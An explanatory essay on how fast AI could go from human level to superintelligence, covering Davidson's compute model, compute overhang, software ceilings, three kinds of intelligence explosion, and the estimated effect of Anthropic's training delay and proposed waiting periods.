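AI's help halves the time. Suppose human-level AI is eight orders of magnitude of effective compute away, and people alone cover one a year.

| When AI starts to help | From first help to human level | Human-level AI arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| Only at human level | – | 8 years |
| One order of magnitude before | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| Four orders of magnitude before | 2 years | 6 years |

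All three curves are identical for the first four years. After that, the third is always the highest because people do as much research as in the other two cases and AI adds to it. This is why a gradual curve lies above a sudden one.

The period that gets longer here ends at human level, where takeoff as defined above begins, so Christiano's argument applies less to the time from human level to superintelligence. Early help from weaker systems could shorten that time, because research would already be moving fast, or lengthen it, because those systems would already have found the easy improvements.

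There is now good evidence that AI speeds up AI progress before it reaches human level. If METR's figures are right and AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a year at that pace brings about eight extra months of progress. But the comparison between gradual and sudden curves holds only if human-level AI is equally hard to build in both cases. People who think every improvement in AI is hard will expect a gradual rise that comes late, while people who think a modest system could set off an explosion will expect a sudden rise soon. This could explain why Yudkowsky found that believers in slow takeoff usually expect the big effects later.

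### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson's report uses the same inputs to calculate when human-level AI will arrive and how long AI will take to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. The first input is the amount of computation needed to train human-level AI with 2020 methods. Davidson's best guess was 10³⁶ operations. He estimated that AI able to do 20% of tasks would need 10³², which is four orders of magnitude less, but he considered a gap of anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

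The next step is to estimate how fast the largest training run grows:

effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

If AI didn't help with research, effective compute would at first grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Growth would slow to 0.4 once the largest training run could no longer use a larger share of the world's chips. Crossing the gap would take about eight years, or twelve in a more careful calculation that includes additional bottlenecks.

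AI's help with research cuts the twelve years to about five. If AI does half of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and research goes at least twice as fast. If AI labour is abundant, research could go eight times as fast, because Davidson assumes that extra work on some tasks partly makes up for a shortage on others. When AI does a share s of the tasks, the speed-up lies between 1/(1 − s) and 1/(1 − s)³. Across thousands of runs of the model with different inputs, the median is about three years, partly because many of those runs have a smaller gap.

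Davidson also ran the model with a much lower training requirement.

| | Median requirement of 10³⁶ | Median requirement of 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of human-level AI by | 2029 | 2027 |
| Median date of human-level AI | 2043 | 2033 |
| Median time from 20% to 100% of tasks | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10% chance that this takes longer than | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

A lower training requirement brings the date forward by ten years and also makes the rise faster, partly because the gap can't be larger than the whole distance from the largest existing training run to human level. The largest run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a requirement of 10³¹ left at most 6.5 orders of magnitude for the gap.

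The other reason is the supply of chips. If AI starts to transform the economy early, the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so a company can quickly enlarge it by using more of them. Even without AI's help, crossing a gap of two orders of magnitude would take two or three years, compared with eight years for a gap of four.

AI that takes less computation to train could arrive sooner, but its developer could run fewer copies of it at first. On Davidson's assumptions, a company that can train a system with 10³⁶ operations in about four months could use the same chips to run ten trillion copies of it. If training took only 10²⁸ operations and each copy still took the same computation to run, the company could run 100,000. Davidson warns that if training took even less, there might be too few AI researchers to speed up research much.

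The main version's dates now look much too late compared with the forecasts of November 2026, and with newer data the model's date moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Two of its inputs were too cautious. It assumed that the efficiency of training software doubles only every two and a half years, which Davidson called conservative, and that investors would not recognize AI's potential until about 2034.

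If the model is right about the link, anyone who moves the date earlier for this reason should also expect a faster rise. The link has less support than the earlier date. Many of the fastest takeoffs in the model result from rapid growth in the share of chips used for a single training run, whereas Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to algorithms.

Davidson also finds three beliefs hard to reconcile: that AI will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before it reaches human level, that human-level AI is not extremely hard to train, and that decades will pass between those earnings and human-level AI. With so much money at stake, investment and automated research should close the gap within about ten years. Boris can avoid this conflict because his long wait comes after AI reaches human level. But Davidson expected the stage after human level to take less than a year, so Boris still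 needs a strong bottleneck to explain the wait.

### Does waiting leave computing power unused?

In Davidson's model, an early start makes the rise faster. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued the opposite. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes him as writing that an early start would probably mean a slower takeoff because of "less of a compute overhang". An overhang is computing power that companies could quickly put into training but haven't yet. If human-level AI arrives late, chips will be cheaper and more plentiful, and whoever builds it could scale it up at once.

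If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, a dollar will buy 16 times as much after a ten-year delay. That is 1.2 orders of magnitude, or about 14 months of progress at the recent pace. An overhang of that size could shorten a two-year takeoff to less than a year, but it would hardly affect one that lasts decades.

The obvious reply is that companies would already be using computing power that cheap. In 2023 Davidson estimated that the largest training run could grow by three or four orders of magnitude just by taking a larger share of the world's chips. By 2030 companies would have left only one or two orders of magnitude of that room, so on these figures waiting reduces the overhang.

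Altman's argument works only if something stops companies from using the chips. That could be a missing insight, as in Ana's forecast, or a legal limit on training runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that such a limit leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if they can then largely catch up to where they would have been. A limit that rises a little each year would avoid the sudden jump.

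Spending more on AI now doesn't necessarily slow takeoff. In the simple model in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, earlier investment makes takeoff significantly faster if spending would otherwise still have been below its maximum when takeoff began. If spending would have reached its maximum by then anyway, earlier investment doesn't change takeoff's top speed.

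Some overhang exists even without a pause. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 12,000 H100 chips at full speed for 100 days, and the leading companies have many times that number. They use those chips to run experiments and serve customers, but a company could move many of them to one large run if it thought superintelligence was close. The overhang argument is therefore a weak reason to hurry, though it is a good reason to be careful about how a pause ends.

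### How the ceiling affects the duration

A distant ceiling gives progress more time to accelerate. Hadshar and colleagues conclude that higher limits mean both more progress in total and a higher top speed. The size of the effect depends on the strength of the software loop. The two rules from Davidson and Houlden's simulation, with the same inputs as in the earlier hand calculation, give these peak speeds:

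| Returns parameter r at the start | Ceiling 20 doublings away (6 orders of magnitude) | Ceiling 60 doublings away (18 orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.08 times the starting pace | 1.22 times |
| 2.4 | 2.6 times | 16 times |

With a weak loop, the ceiling barely changes the top speed, but it still affects the duration because progress slows as software approaches the ceiling. At an r of 1.2, the first 15 doublings take 149 days if the ceiling is 60 doublings away and 221 days if it is 20 away. If superintelligence were 25 doublings above the starting point, software alone could not reach it under the 20-doubling ceiling. Takeoff could then finish only after more or better chips arrived.

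If returns worsen steadily as AI approaches the ceiling, the link between how long takeoff lasts and how high the ceiling is becomes almost simple arithmetic. But software could also improve at full speed and then stop abruptly, in which case we could infer nothing about the ceiling from the duration until AI hit it. The start date matters too, because software gains made before takeoff leave less room for gains during it.

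### Three explosions in sequence

Takeoff could continue after software reaches its ceiling. Hadshar and colleagues describe three kinds of intelligence explosion, each adding a feedback loop to the one before.

| Explosion | Work that AI takes over | Slowest step in the newest loop | Odds that progress accelerates | Room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training a model, about 3 months | 50% | 12 |
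| AI-technology | Chip research as well | Fitting out factories and printing chips, many months | 75% | 18 |
| Full-stack | Building and running chip factories as well | Building factories, years | 90% | 23 with energy captured on Earth |

Hadshar and colleagues expect the feedback loop in software to start first, followed by those in chip research and then chip production, because software work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own researchers doing it. Chip research requires physical experiments, and much of its knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies. Chip production also needs capable robots. The later loops start slowly but could become very fast. Fruit flies, and so their brains, can double in number within days, which they take as evidence that machines could in principle multiply computing power about as quickly.

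How long takeoff lasts depends on where superintelligence lies relative to the software ceiling. Suppose superintelligence is five orders of magnitude above human level. In Hadshar and colleagues' rapid scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months, so AI passes superintelligence without waiting for new factories. The software explosion also shortens the delays in making chips, so the later explosions begin before anyone notices a slowdown.

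In the "bumpy" scenario, where software stalls after about three orders of magnitude, chips improving at their recent pace would take four years to add the remaining two. In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip research is enough to speed up progress, which continues at about its 2020–2024 pace until automated factories accelerate it. The five orders of magnitude could take most of five years. But if superintelligence were only two orders of magnitude away, the bumpy scenario would reach it as quickly as the rapid one.

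The type of explosion also affects who controls it. Hadshar and colleagues expect a software explosion to happen in the United States, possibly inside one company, because most of the chips and leading developers are there. Once progress depends on better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence because they help make them. A full-stack explosion would favour countries that can build industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. A longer takeoff is therefore likely to spread power more widely.

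### What a delay buys

People who agree about the date of AGI can still disagree about whether to slow AI down. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't worried expect a very slow takeoff. She would welcome a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before facing that of 2200. Someone who expects AI to change little would have less reason to want that delay.

A delay before takeoff also has a different effect from an equal delay during it. A six-week halt to all AI development at some point before human-level AI arrives would delay the start of takeoff by six weeks without changing its length. The same halt just after human-level AI arrives would make takeoff six weeks longer. That would lengthen the three-month takeoff Ana expects by half, but would barely change the length of the one Boris expects.

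During the later pause, researchers could test their safety methods on human-level systems instead of guessing what such systems will be like. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives this as a reason that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. Governments also tend to regulate in response to what they can see, and people adapt to AI by using it.

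An early pause can use up some of that later time. One commenter on the post guessed that pausing for six months now would shorten takeoff by three months, because chips would keep improving during the pause. By that estimate, the pause is worthwhile if a month during takeoff is worth the same as a month now, but it loses more than it gains if a month during takeoff is worth more than twice as much. Another commenter guessed that, for safety research, it is worth ten times as much. The first guess assumes that developers quickly put the better chips to use when the pause ends.

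The right moment for a pause is also hard to recognise. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore favours measures that governments can adjust as they learn more, such as a cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate.

Anthropic's recent delay was much weaker than a general halt. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed on 30 November 2026 that it had postponed a training run. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No safety incident prompted the decision, according to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining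 Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks that this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues, so the January run can use methods that the company discovers in the meantime. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow the company more than the postponed run does.

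Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research on more capable AI. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model as Lifland to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence.

| Brake | Estimated delay |
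|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2 weeks; TED-AI: 4 weeks; superintelligence: 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence: 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2 months; TED-AI: 3.5–5 months |

The 14-day wait is a third as long as the training delay, but it postpones superintelligence by 37 days rather than two or three, because it applies again in every round of improvement. Even the longer wait has a limited effect, since researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. These estimates all come from the same forecasting model, which was badly wrong about how much AI was speeding up research in 2026. But the gap between 37 days and two or three is large enough that it probably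 reflects a real difference between the two delays.

Critics want much more than 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that he was almost speechless at how inadequate that is. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) agrees that developers need to slow down but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

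How long one country can wait without falling behind depends on its lead. Amodei says leads over Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If takeoff takes three months, as Ana expects, a country with a six-month lead could pause for almost three months and still reach superintelligence before its rival reached human level. If takeoff takes 26 years, a six-month lead gives a country very little extra time, but governments have decades to negotiate.
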